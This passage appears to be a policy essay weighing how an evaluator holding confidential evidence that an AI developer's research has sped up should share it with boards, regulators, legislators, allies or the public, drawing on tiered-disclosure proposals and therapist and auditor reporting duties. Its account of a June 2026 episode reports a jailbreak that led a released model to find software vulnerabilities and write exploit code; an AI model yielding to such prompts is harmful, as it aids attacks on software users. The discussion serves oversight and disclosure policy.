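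However, an outsider has only METR's word for that. Readers can't tell whether a conclusion has been softened without comparing it with the evidence, which this arrangement keeps private. Someone else would have to make that comparison, though they need not be a member of the public.

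## The case for telling governments first, in confidence

A government could compare METR's conclusions with the evidence behind them, which members of the public cannot do. It could also act on what it found, since a regulator can order tests and a security agency can help a company guard its models against theft. People who want holders to tell governments first argue that evidence should go to those who can use it, and reach wider audiences later or in less detail. This is tiered disclosure, in which different audiences get different amounts of information and the smallest audience usually gets the most.

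A holder can brief a government in confidence and still publish its conclusions. METR was free to publish its conclusions in November, so a confidential briefing would have added only the underlying evidence. If a developer can also veto publication of the conclusions, officials may be the only outsiders who hear them.

However, unless the contract allows it, a private briefing to a minister breaks a promise of confidentiality just as a press release does. The main proposals for tiered disclosure largely avoid this problem because they cover developers reporting on themselves. An outside holder would need the developer to agree to the briefing, preferably before the holder sees any data.

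### Who should get what

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers give details of their training runs, such as compute, data and methods, only to governments. Developers would share evidence of risks and descriptions of safeguards with governments, independent experts, and other developers that contribute information of their own. A report on a dangerous incident would describe what happened but not how the company built the model.

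Evidence of acceleration is hard to place in this scheme. Most of it describes how a company trains its models, so it would go only to governments, but a speed-up is also a risk that experts and rivals might need to know about. Kolt and colleagues accept that their categories overlap and give no precise rule for separating them. One solution is to tell experts how fast capabilities are growing and show the training records only to governments.

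Belfield argues for telling governments early because officials who first hear of a powerful model from a company's blog post may overreact with "miscalibrated clampdowns". Officials who have several figures can also check them against each other, because a training run's length, compute and amount of data should roughly match the capability the company expects. They could check a claim of acceleration in the same way, by comparing growth in capabilities with growth in compute, but not if they have only the headline number.

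The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers tests of whether AI could help someone cause biological harm. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It proposes publishing the main findings and limitations of such tests, sharing detailed analysis with trusted agencies, researchers and developers, and limiting details of exploitable flaws to those who need them. More people could learn those details after a fix, or after a set period such as twelve months.

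Nobody can patch acceleration, but a time limit on secrecy could still work, since rivals would learn less from year-old training records. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests that researchers might publish little beyond the overall level of risk if a model has crossed a danger threshold. That makes sense when the details would help someone build a weapon, but for acceleration it would give the public the least information in the most serious cases.

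### A ladder of audiences

The table combines these proposals into one ladder. A conclusion is a statement such as "progress has doubled"; indicator values are the measured growth rates and their uncertainty; and raw data are the underlying scores, compute records and interviews. The ratings for leaks are judgements, not measurements.

| Audience | What it can do | Risk of a leak | What it needs |
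|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's board | Slow a training run or correct a misleading public statement | Very low, since the data already belong to the company | Raw data |
| Home regulator | Order tests and check the company's claims | Low if few officials have access | Indicator values, with raw data for technical staff |
| Security agencies | Protect models from theft and prepare for attacks | Low outside government, but agencies may use the data for their own purposes | Indicator values, with raw data on specific threats |
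| Legislature | Change the law, fund preparations and compel testimony | High, because many people with political motives would have access | Conclusion and indicator values, with raw data for a few expert staff |
| Allied governments | Prepare their own countries and negotiate joint limits | Moderate, and higher with each country added | Conclusion and indicator values |
| Rival developers | Improve safeguards or agree to slow down together | Telling them is itself the leak the company fears | Conclusion |
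| General public | Prepare, vote and put pressure on governments | Certain | Conclusion, its uncertainty and a notice of what is missing |

Leaks become much more likely as the audience grows. If each reader had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the evidence, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent with 20 readers and 87 per cent with 200. The 1 per cent is invented, but the calculation shows why a holder might give raw data to a small technical office and only indicator values to a parliament.

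Telling the board carries the least risk, because no outsider learns anything. In August, Anthropic's directors could have asked for a clearer public statement of how close the company thought it was to a doubling. But directors also have a duty to the company and may decide to do nothing, so the holder needs to set a deadline for them to act before going to the regulator.

Kolt and colleagues set four tests for any government body that receives sensitive reports. It must be able to keep the information safe, be able to understand it, have the resources and legal power to respond, and be independent enough to respond impartially. Few bodies will pass all four, so Kolt and colleagues suggest that a developer could send some evidence to one agency and not to others.

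Rival developers have had a formal channel for some of this information since March 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum's member companies agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments, according to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum also warned that a body receiving reports may be unable to act on them.

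### What happened in June 2026

In June 2026 Amazon privately warned the US government about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) for an AI company's product, and the government acted within about a day. Amazon had tested a model that was already on the market, and there is no sign that it broke a promise of confidentiality. The case is therefore evidence of how officials handle a private warning, but not of how developers respond to a broken promise.

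On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against misuse, including in cyberattacks. Amazon's researchers found prompts that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

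At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon may not have volunteered its warning. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

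On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. That evening the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Officials gave several reasons for the order, though not in its text. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not specify the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The next day David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, but a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials also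 accused Anthropic of failing to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity, and said the company had earlier given Mythos to a foreign entity tied to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic's side replied that the government had approved Fable's release and that the company had cut off the foreign entity, a telecoms firm, without being threatened.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that, according to an unnamed source, officials had also acted because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said that nobody had raised this in its talks with the White House about the jailbreak. Critics thought the real motive was an older dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *Reason* magazine wrote that the order looked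 like retaliation. Sacks denied any connection.

The jailbreak alone seems too minor to explain the response. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but dozens of security experts made much the same argument in an open letter quoted in Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026). However, in Axios's *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that the government had run its own tests, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had found Anthropic's first fixes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases,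 and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Amazon's report probably triggered a step that some officials already wanted. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. A holder who takes evidence about a company to a government can't assume that officials will judge it separately from their existing quarrels with that company.

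Officials also narrowed the warning when they acted on it. Jassy had described a problem with all frontier models, but the order covered only Anthropic's. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. The press had named Amazon as the source by 13 June, so an evaluator that briefs a government in secret should expect developers to find out.

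Independent experts saw the evidence too late to influence the order. If Amazon's report had gone to a few of them at the same time as to Bessent, as Kolt and colleagues recommend for evidence of risk, the experts could have told officials that other models could do the same things. Someone holding evidence of acceleration could make a similar mistake less likely by asking the government to consult outside experts, under the same secrecy, before it acts.

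### What else could go wrong

A government might treat evidence of acceleration as an opportunity. Officials who learn that a domestic company has doubled its pace may want to use its models first, or to help it go faster so that a foreign rival does not catch up. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), before the June order President Trump delayed an executive order that would have set up voluntary reporting of advanced AI releases, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. Nobody has yet shown that a government used confidential evidence of acceleration to speed up its own companies, but the motive is plain enough that a holder should take it seriously.

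Officials might also ignore a private warning without anyone outside government noticing. A published warning leaves a record that journalists and opposition politicians can use. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress wrote that Congress had "so far completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI development. They were writing about public incidents, which are harder to ignore than a confidential briefing. A holder could guard against being ignored by telling officials in advance when it will take the matter to the next audience.

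Companies may tell governments less if they see that a private report can lead to an order like the one in June. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned of this at the time, Nolan reports. When the controls ended, however, Anthropic publicly promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. METR's team started work inside the company six weeks later. But Anthropic made its promises under heavy pressure, and a company that has not yet attracted official attention might decide to keep quiet.

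Those promises cover models, safeguards and misuse, but not how fast Anthropic's research is going. A government that tests each model shortly before release can learn what the model can do, but it won't necessarily learn that the next one will arrive in half the usual time. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether official channels provide that information. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework for frontier models in August but declined to publish it.

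Allied countries have a further reason to worry, because the June order did not exempt them. According to the MP Al Carns, British hospitals, companies and researchers lost a tool they had been using. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the order covered all foreign nationals, so the institute's staff became ineligible to use the model. French politicians called for AI that no foreign government could switch off. According to Axios, it was still uncertain in early July when allied countries would get the models back. If evidence of acceleration goes only to the developer's home government, allies will depend on that government for both the warning and the models they might need to respond.

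A holder could brief an allied institute at the same time as the home regulator. This would make it harder for one government to bury the evidence or keep the advantage for itself. But it would increase the risk of a leak, and the home government might regard the briefing as a security breach. The developer, and probably the home government, would have to agree in advance.

### Compelling the company to hand over the evidence

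Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, legally ordering it to produce documents or testify. Legislators would then get the evidence without METR having to break its promise. Developers would also have less reason to punish evaluators for the disclosure, because the order would go to Anthropic, which owns the data.

A subpoena also has more force than a letter. In a second letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that Anthropic had been unwilling to give them information about security incidents. The UK committee that wrote to Anthropic about the METR report has had no more success so far. Anthropic would risk legal penalties if it ignored a subpoena, but it could challenge the order in court and delay disclosure for months. If acceleration continues at the pace METR described, the data might be out of date by the time legislators saw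 them.

Congress is also a risky audience for raw data. A committee could reduce the risk by having a few technically trained staff with security clearances read the records in a closed session, then report indicator values to the members. Members of both parties could then check METR's conclusions without relying on the goodwill of a single administration. But the majority party generally controls subpoenas, and it may not want to embarrass a president of its own party or slow an industry it supports.

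Legislators can demand evidence only if they know it exists. Piper and Mowshowitz could call for a subpoena because METR had published its conclusions and said that Anthropic had removed much of the support for them. If METR had given the same warning only to officials in confidence, Congress might not have known there was anything to ask for.

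## The case for giving the public the evidence

A published conclusion lets legislators ask for the evidence behind it. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of that evidence as they can, and calls this aim evidence transparency.

Cotra made this argument in September 2026 about loss of control, the danger that people will no longer be able to stop or correct AI systems. AI R&D acceleration is part of that problem because nobody can put a firm limit on the danger, even for the coming months, without knowing whether AI will suddenly start improving itself much faster. Cotra wanted evaluators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses and looking for evidence for or against them. Many people at the time wanted evaluators to verify companies' safety claims, but Cotra thought most of those claims were too vague to verify.

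### What outsiders could do with it

One of the three benefits Cotra expects is common knowledge among companies. Their researchers already study rivals' papers and risk reports but rarely find enough detail to copy a safety practice. Common knowledge about acceleration would also help companies that wanted to slow down together, since they would need to agree on how fast each was moving.

Publication would also bring in scientists from outside the industry. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they have much less to gain than company employees from going faster. Cotra therefore expects safety standards would balance safety and speed differently if outsiders helped write them.

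The remaining benefit is that the public could check the evaluators' work. METR was able to criticize the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report while accepting its conclusion, but no outsider can review METR's own November estimate as thoroughly. If evaluators publish only their conclusions, the public would also struggle to notice if a company chose a friendly evaluator.

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes how an independent analyst read the biological-risk tests that OpenAI had published for its o1-preview model and could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk. The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either. A reader who had seen only the final rating could not have found this problem.

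Outsiders have done similar work on acceleration with public benchmark data. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability and found that one, built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggested this was because the benchmark gives models only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. Other researchers can test that explanation, but outsiders can't test the analysis of bottlenecks that Anthropic redacted.

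CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says better access to indicators would be valuable, though it warns that more data might not produce agreement. Experts disagree about acceleration partly because they make different assumptions about how AI research works, according to the paper, so they could read the same new data differently. Extra readers help most when evidence is ambiguous. During METR's spring pilot, there were months when only a small group inside METR could discuss all the companies' information. According to Cotra's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), new considerations came up once the group could talk to more of its peers.

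### The people exposed to the danger

Another argument for openness is based on consent. People have a claim to know what a company is doing if it could seriously harm them, whether or not their knowing leads to better policy. Medicine follows the same principle, since a patient can properly agree to an operation only after hearing what might go wrong.

A patient who wants a second opinion needs to share their scans with another doctor, even though patients rarely need to read the scans themselves. Someone who doubts METR's estimate is in much the same position, so in that case the comparison supports publishing more than the conclusions.

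The comparison also has a limit, because a patient can refuse an operation but no individual can opt out of faster AI progress. People can consent to it only through politics. Byrne (2026) relied on this idea in a second letter to Anthropic, writing that the committee must have evidence "that allows us to judge the risks faced by our country and constituents". That is a reason to show the evidence to elected representatives, in confidence if necessary. But doing so would not help people in countries whose representatives will never see the evidence, and publication may be the only way for them to learn about it.

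Those same people would be harmed if publication helped other developers speed up. The need for their consent is therefore a strong reason to publish how large and how uncertain the danger is, but a weaker reason to publish details that only a developer could use.

AI company staff made a related demand in June 2024, in an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous. They wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell civil society, while broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking up. They asked companies to:

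- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff raise concerns openly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- refrain from punishing staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

This demand was narrower than evidence transparency. The signatories treated releasing confidential information as a last resort and said staff should release no more than necessary. They were also writing about employees, whereas an evaluator such as METR negotiates its own contract and can ask for publication rights in advance.

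OpenAI had begun releasing former staff from non-disparagement agreements shortly before the letter, after the press reported on the agreements. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the company's agreements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or within the company. This covers part of what the signatories wanted, but it does not cover disclosure to the press.

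### All the research, or only the evidence behind a conclusion

One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which now asks for far more than the letter did. In its *Plan A*, the United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly and make nearly all AI research public. Anyone could see the training code and designs that a company's own researchers see and run the same experiments. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), customer data and a few other things would stay secret.

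Cotra likes this idea, partly because METR's questions in the spring pilot were restricted. METR had to show that each question had an obvious connection to the risk of misalignment, so it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on whatever looked odd. An investigator under that restriction can look into known dangers but will probably miss unexpected ones.

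Making AI research public would cost companies most of the value of their intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Under the proposal in *Plan A*, China would open its research in return, but an evaluator who published one company's research would get no such concession from anyone.

Evidence transparency requires publishing only the evidence that supports a conclusion about risk. If the conclusion is that Anthropic has doubled its pace, the public would get the measurements and analysis behind "doubled", but not the training code. Cotra accepts some gaps even in that evidence. For the report on the Hugging Face incident, METR's investigators published an appendix on their methods but kept their prompts and code private.

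### Rivals, misreadings and lost access

Anthropic objects that the evidence would help other developers. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Belfield quotes, it and fifteen other companies had already promised public transparency about how they assess risks, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company therefore cannot rely on commercial sensitivity alone and must also consider what the public would gain. White's reply to Parliament included no estimate of that benefit for any of the redacted material.

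Lay readers might also misunderstand the evidence. METR's best-known chart tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes researchers and Wall Street investors poring over the chart, some looking to confirm what they already believed.

Even specialists can disagree about what a simple number means. METR's Thomas Kwa reinterpreted a productivity figure that Anthropic published for the second quarter of 2026, and noted that some METR colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. Readers debated how far extra code reflects extra research. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, they could at most double the number of projects they finish, because the other work would fill all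 their time. If a company produces far more than twice as much code, then either it is writing code it would not have bothered with before, or the proportions are not fixed. A reader who took the growth in code as the growth in research would be badly misled.

However, people also misread conclusions given without data, and Kwa could challenge the usual reading of Anthropic's figure only because the company had published it. The risk of misreading is a good reason to publish an explanation with the data, but not to withhold the data.

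The objection about access is harder to answer. A holder who won't promise secrecy may see less. Cotra's position is that evaluators should bargain for publication rights and then use them fully, not that they may break a promise once made. But if a company insists on removing most of the best evidence, as Anthropic did, the evaluator can only accept the terms or leave. Companies could partly fix this themselves. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of its researchers wrote that AI companies had released a lot of useful data on acceleration over the previous six months and could release much more.

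### Aggregates and delays

A holder of confidential evidence can release part of it in several ways. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* divides information about internally used models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and considers how to reduce the risks of disclosing each. Combining figures from several companies and delaying publication both seem useful for releasing evidence of acceleration.

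Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect confidential reports from companies, possibly aggregated across the industry. They think this would work for data on how companies divide their compute, how they split spending between AI and people, and how often they use AI for high-stakes decisions. A government could then publish the totals without identifying any company.

Aggregates work poorly when there are only a few companies. If two companies report an average, each can work out the other's figure exactly. With four, each can still work out the average of its three rivals. An average can also hide the most important fact, such as one company pulling far ahead. If one company has tripled its pace while three others are each moving at 1.2 times their old rate, the average is 1.65, the same as if all four had sped up by 1.65 times. A government would probably respond very differently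 to these two situations.

Delayed publication works better for evidence that quickly loses its commercial value. For example, a forecast of a future model's scores is of little use to rivals once the model is on sale. If the contract fixed a publication date, outsiders could eventually check whether the holder's original conclusion was reasonable. An evaluator who knew this would also have less reason to soften the conclusion.

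But delayed evidence is not much use as a warning. If Anthropic is advancing twice as fast as before, a twelve-month delay now covers as much progress as a two-year delay used to. Its secrets would also go out of date sooner, so delays could be shorter. Six months might now protect a company about as well as twelve months did at the old pace.

### Publishing a finding without the recipe

METR has published estimates of how much faster Anthropic's benchmark index is growing. These estimates reveal no training methods, but readers can learn little from them about why growth is faster. METR could explain more of the cause by publishing how much each factor contributed relative to the others, instead of the underlying records.

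Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old pace of progress was 100, with 50 coming from growth in training compute and 50 from better methods. Suppose also that compute is still growing at its old rate and so still contributes 50. If the overall pace is now 190, in line with METR's estimate of 1.9 times, better methods must contribute 140, so they are improving 2.8 times as fast as before. This assumes that the two contributions can be added together. The table repeats the calculation across the range of METR's estimates.

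| Overall speed-up the reader accepts | Compute supplies | Methods supply | Speed-up in methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 50 | 90 | 1.8 times |
| 1.5 times | 50 | 100 | 2 times |
| 1.9 times | 50 | 140 | 2.8 times |
| 2.8 times | 50 | 230 | 4.6 times |

A sceptic who prefers the estimate of 1.4 could now see that methods would still be improving almost twice as fast. Rivals would learn how much of Anthropic's earlier progress came from compute and how much from methods, but not what the methods were. If that was still too revealing, METR could say only that compute had supplied between 40 and 60 per cent of that progress. At an overall speed-up of 1.9, methods would then be improving between 2.5 and 3.3 times as fast, so readers would lose little by being given a range.

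Readers would still have to trust METR's measurements, and they would not know how much of the improvement in methods came from AI rather than hiring. METR could also publish growth in research staff in the same relative form. This would probably do Anthropic little harm, since Chan and colleagues think outsiders could estimate researcher headcount from public sources.

### Evidence that gives away the method

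Relative figures work when the finding is a quantity, but some of the most useful evidence is an explanation. In a breakdown by stage of training, for example, making the numbers less precise would protect little, because rivals would gain most from learning which stage is fastest.

According to the July note, the most uncertain part of the feedback loop is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. A holder could publish how many improvements AI had found and how much compute each one saved. A sceptic would ask whether the improvements were new, and whether people would have found them just as quickly. Outsiders could not judge that without seeing the improvements, and a rival who saw them could use them.

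Evidence about bottlenecks has the same problem. Suppose outsiders expect a company to slow down because it will run out of good training data, but the company has found a substitute. The substitute itself is the best evidence that the company won't slow down. The holder can publish its conclusion that data won't be a constraint, but only someone with the same access could check it.

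## When danger overrides professional secrecy: therapists and auditors

Therapists and auditors, like AI evaluators, learn things in confidence that few other outsiders could discover. The law sometimes requires both to break that confidence. The rules differ in who must be in danger, how sure the professional must be and whom they must tell.

### The Tarasoff case

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she could easily be identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore wrote to the campus police asking for help. The police detained Poddar, thought he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away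 from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter, and told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes and to make no further attempt to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

That is the account her parents gave when they sued. The state's highest court decided only whether the parents could bring a case on these facts, not whether the therapists had been negligent.

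The California Supreme Court's first ruling in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974) created a duty to warn. It required therapists to give a warning when they concluded, or should have concluded, that one was essential to avert danger from a patient. *Back to the Past in California* (Weinstock, Vari and colleagues, 2006) recounts how the American Psychiatric Association then asked for a rehearing, arguing that therapists are bad at predicting violence and that the ruling would damage the trust on which therapy depends. Unusually, the court agreed.

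The second ruling, the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), replaced the duty to warn with a duty to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A therapist might do that by warning the victim, by telling the police or in some other way. The duty depends on three conditions:

- **A special relationship.** People generally have no duty to control someone else's conduct, or to warn about it, unless they have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. A therapist has one with a patient. The campus police also knew of the threat, but they had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff and so owed her no warning.
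- **A serious danger of violence.** The therapist must have recognised the danger, or have missed it when the profession's standards required recognising it.
- **A foreseeable victim.** The therapist need not know the victim's name, but must be able to identify them readily.

Even then, the therapist should disclose only what is necessary to avert the danger, and do so discreetly.

The court accepted that predictions of violence are often wrong. It had recently required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could confine someone as a mentally disordered sex offender. But a warning harms a patient much less than confinement does, so the court thought weaker evidence could justify one. By the same reasoning, an AI evaluator would need less certainty to brief a regulator than the regulator would need to halt a training run.

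Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He objected to holding therapists liable for dangers they had failed to predict, because he saw no reliable professional standard for making such predictions. His narrower rule would suit evaluators of AI R&D acceleration better than the majority's. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up depended so heavily on the choice of analysis that a court would struggle to say what a competent evaluator should have concluded.

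### When nobody can identify the victim

In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the California Supreme Court refused to extend the duty to a threat against an unspecified person. The county had released a juvenile offender, James F., into his mother's custody on temporary leave. It knew he had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, without saying which one, but it did not tell his mother, the police or local parents. Within 24 hours of his release, he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away.

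The majority held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because the boy belonged to a large group of possible targets and nobody could have identified him in advance. Its reasons were mostly practical. California had about 315,000 people on probation in 1977, and frequent general warnings would have made each one easier to miss. Parents already told their children to beware of strangers. Telling the police would have achieved little unless the police also had a duty to act.

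Justice Tobriner, who had written both *Tarasoff* opinions, dissented in *Thompson*. He thought the county owed reasonable care to every foreseeable victim, and that whether it could identify the victim affected only how it should protect them. Even if the county could not warn the right child's parents, he argued, it could have warned James's mother, who might have watched him more closely. In *Anthia Vu and Hung T. Vu v. The Singer Company*, a federal judge, Rothstein, later followed *Thompson* as binding law but called its view of foreseeability "myopic".

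California's legislature also narrowed the duty, with a law in force from 1986 that limited it to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. A patient's father told David Goldstein, a psychologist, that the patient might harm a romantic rival. Goldstein urged the father to take his son to hospital, and then argued against the son's discharge. The hospital's psychiatrist discharged the patient anyway, and the next day the patient killed the rival and himself. Because the law was loosely worded, an appeal court held in 2004 that Goldstein could be liable for not warning the victim or the police, despite his efforts to keep the patient in hospital.

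Weinstock, who lobbied for a change in the law, objected that this reading could punish a therapist who carefully chose a better way to protect the victim. The legislature amended the law, effective 2007, so that a warning satisfies the duty but is not the only way to do so. A duty for AI evaluators could have the same flaw if it gave credit only for warnings and not for persuading a developer to pause or correct a misleading statement.

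### Whether the duty made people less safe

Justice Clark, dissenting from the 1976 ruling, predicted that the duty would increase violence. He thought some dangerous people would avoid therapy and others would hide their violent thoughts, so therapists would treat fewer of the patients who most needed help. This is close to the argument that AI companies will shut out an evaluator who breaks a confidence.

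The economist Griffin Edwards tested the prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and found that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicide rates by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5 per cent. His dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), contains an earlier version of the study and explains the method. States adopted different rules at different times, so Edwards could compare each state with itself before and after a change, using data from 1981 to 2003. He adjusted for nationwide changes in each year, let each state follow its own trend, and controlled for unemployment, police spending, suicide rates and many other factors.

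Several checks support the result. The effect was around seven percentage points larger when Edwards left out killings by strangers, as expected if the laws matter most when a patient threatens someone they know. The laws had almost no measurable effect on manslaughter, which people rarely plan and so would rarely discuss with a therapist. Edwards also tested car theft, larceny and robbery, and only about one estimate in ten was significant at the 10 per cent level, which is what chance alone would produce.

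The size of the effect is harder to believe. Edwards cites a British estimate that people recently in contact with mental health services commit about 10 per cent of homicides. If the same were true in the United States and the laws affected only that group, the group would have to commit 50 per cent more homicides to raise the total by 5 per cent. Edwards argues that the laws also affect people who avoid treatment because of them, which makes a 5 per cent rise less implausible but still large.

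Many of the laws also date from the late 1980s, when crack cocaine was probably driving up homicides in many cities. Edwards had no consistent measure of crack use, and combined drug deaths in the earlier years with arrests in the later ones. If crack hit some states hardest just as they adopted a duty to warn, it would have caused some of the homicides that Edwards attributed to the law. California contributes nothing to the main estimate because its duty to warn predates the data.

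The study also does not show whether patients hid their thoughts or stayed away, or whether therapists turned away risky cases. In a 1993 survey that Edwards cites, 60 per cent of therapists thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters, but he warns that therapists had a reason to exaggerate the harm from a law that exposed them to lawsuits.

Edwards recommends letting therapists decide whether to warn, or removing the duty to warn. His evidence for letting them decide is weak. He found no clear effect from laws that permit a warning without requiring one, but only six states adopted such laws during the period he studied, too few for a precise estimate.

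The study makes Clark's fear credible but does not prove it. An AI company would probably react to a duty to warn more deliberately than a patient, because its lawyers would read the exceptions to confidentiality before an evaluator arrived. But a company needs records of its training runs to do its work, whereas a patient's intentions exist only in the patient's mind. An evaluator with a legal right to those records would depend much less on the company's candour.

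### The auditor's ladder

Auditors of companies that sell shares to the US public already work under compulsion. These companies must have their accounts audited, so they can change auditors but cannot do without one. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, tells the auditor what to do about suspected illegality. Its text, in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, of the United States Code, sets out these steps:

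1. An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act works out whether one is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts.
2. As soon as practicable, the auditor tells management and makes sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. The auditor reports to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not put it right in good time, and this failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit report or resignation.
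4. The board has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. The auditor may resign, but must still send the report.

If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the SEC should know by Wednesday. The earlier steps have no fixed deadline, so an argument about whether management has done enough could last much longer.

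Auditors can't be sued privately over what they tell the SEC in these reports, and they can be fined for wilfully failing to send one. The SEC keeps the reports confidential. Of the 29 companies named in them, the SEC had brought actions against eight and was still investigating ten, according to *Review of 10A Reporting* (2003) by Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO). The SEC closed the other eleven cases without formal action, though some of those companies fixed the problem after talking to the SEC. Auditors therefore seem to file few baseless reports. They may also fail to report too often, since by May 2003 the SEC had filed seven actions against auditors for allegedly failing to do so.

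### Bank auditors in the UK

British bank auditors must go to the regulator sooner. The rule followed the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which the Bank of England closed in July 1991 after BCCI's auditor, Price Waterhouse, reported widespread fraud. Since 1987 the law had allowed bank auditors to pass information to the Bank of England, then the banking supervisor, without breaching their duty to the client, but had not required them to do so. Lord Justice Bingham's official inquiry recommended in 1992 that this right become a duty, and regulations made it one in 1994.

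Under the current version, auditors must tell the regulator if they reasonably believe that a bank may have broken a regulatory requirement and that the breach may be materially significant to the regulator. They must also report doubts about whether the bank can stay in business. Auditing standards require them to report without undue delay. They should not tell the directors first if the matter casts doubt on the directors' integrity. The law protects auditors who report in good faith.

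The American auditor has to decide whether someone probably broke the law and whether the company has failed to put it right. The British auditor has to judge whether the regulator needs to know, and can report a danger to the bank's survival even if nobody has done anything wrong.

### Applying the rules to an AI evaluator

The table compares these duties with the position of an evaluator such as METR.

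| | Therapist in California | US company auditor | UK bank auditor | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | A patient, who can usually stay away | A company that must have an audit | A bank that must have an audit | A developer that invited the evaluator |
| People at risk | Someone the therapist can identify | Investors | Depositors and the wider financial system | Potentially everyone |
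| What triggers the duty | A serious danger of violence | A likely illegal act, material and uncorrected | A matter that may be materially significant to the regulator | No comparable trigger, since fast progress is legal |
| Who must hear | Whoever can protect the victim | Management, then the board, then the SEC | The regulator | Whoever the contract allows |

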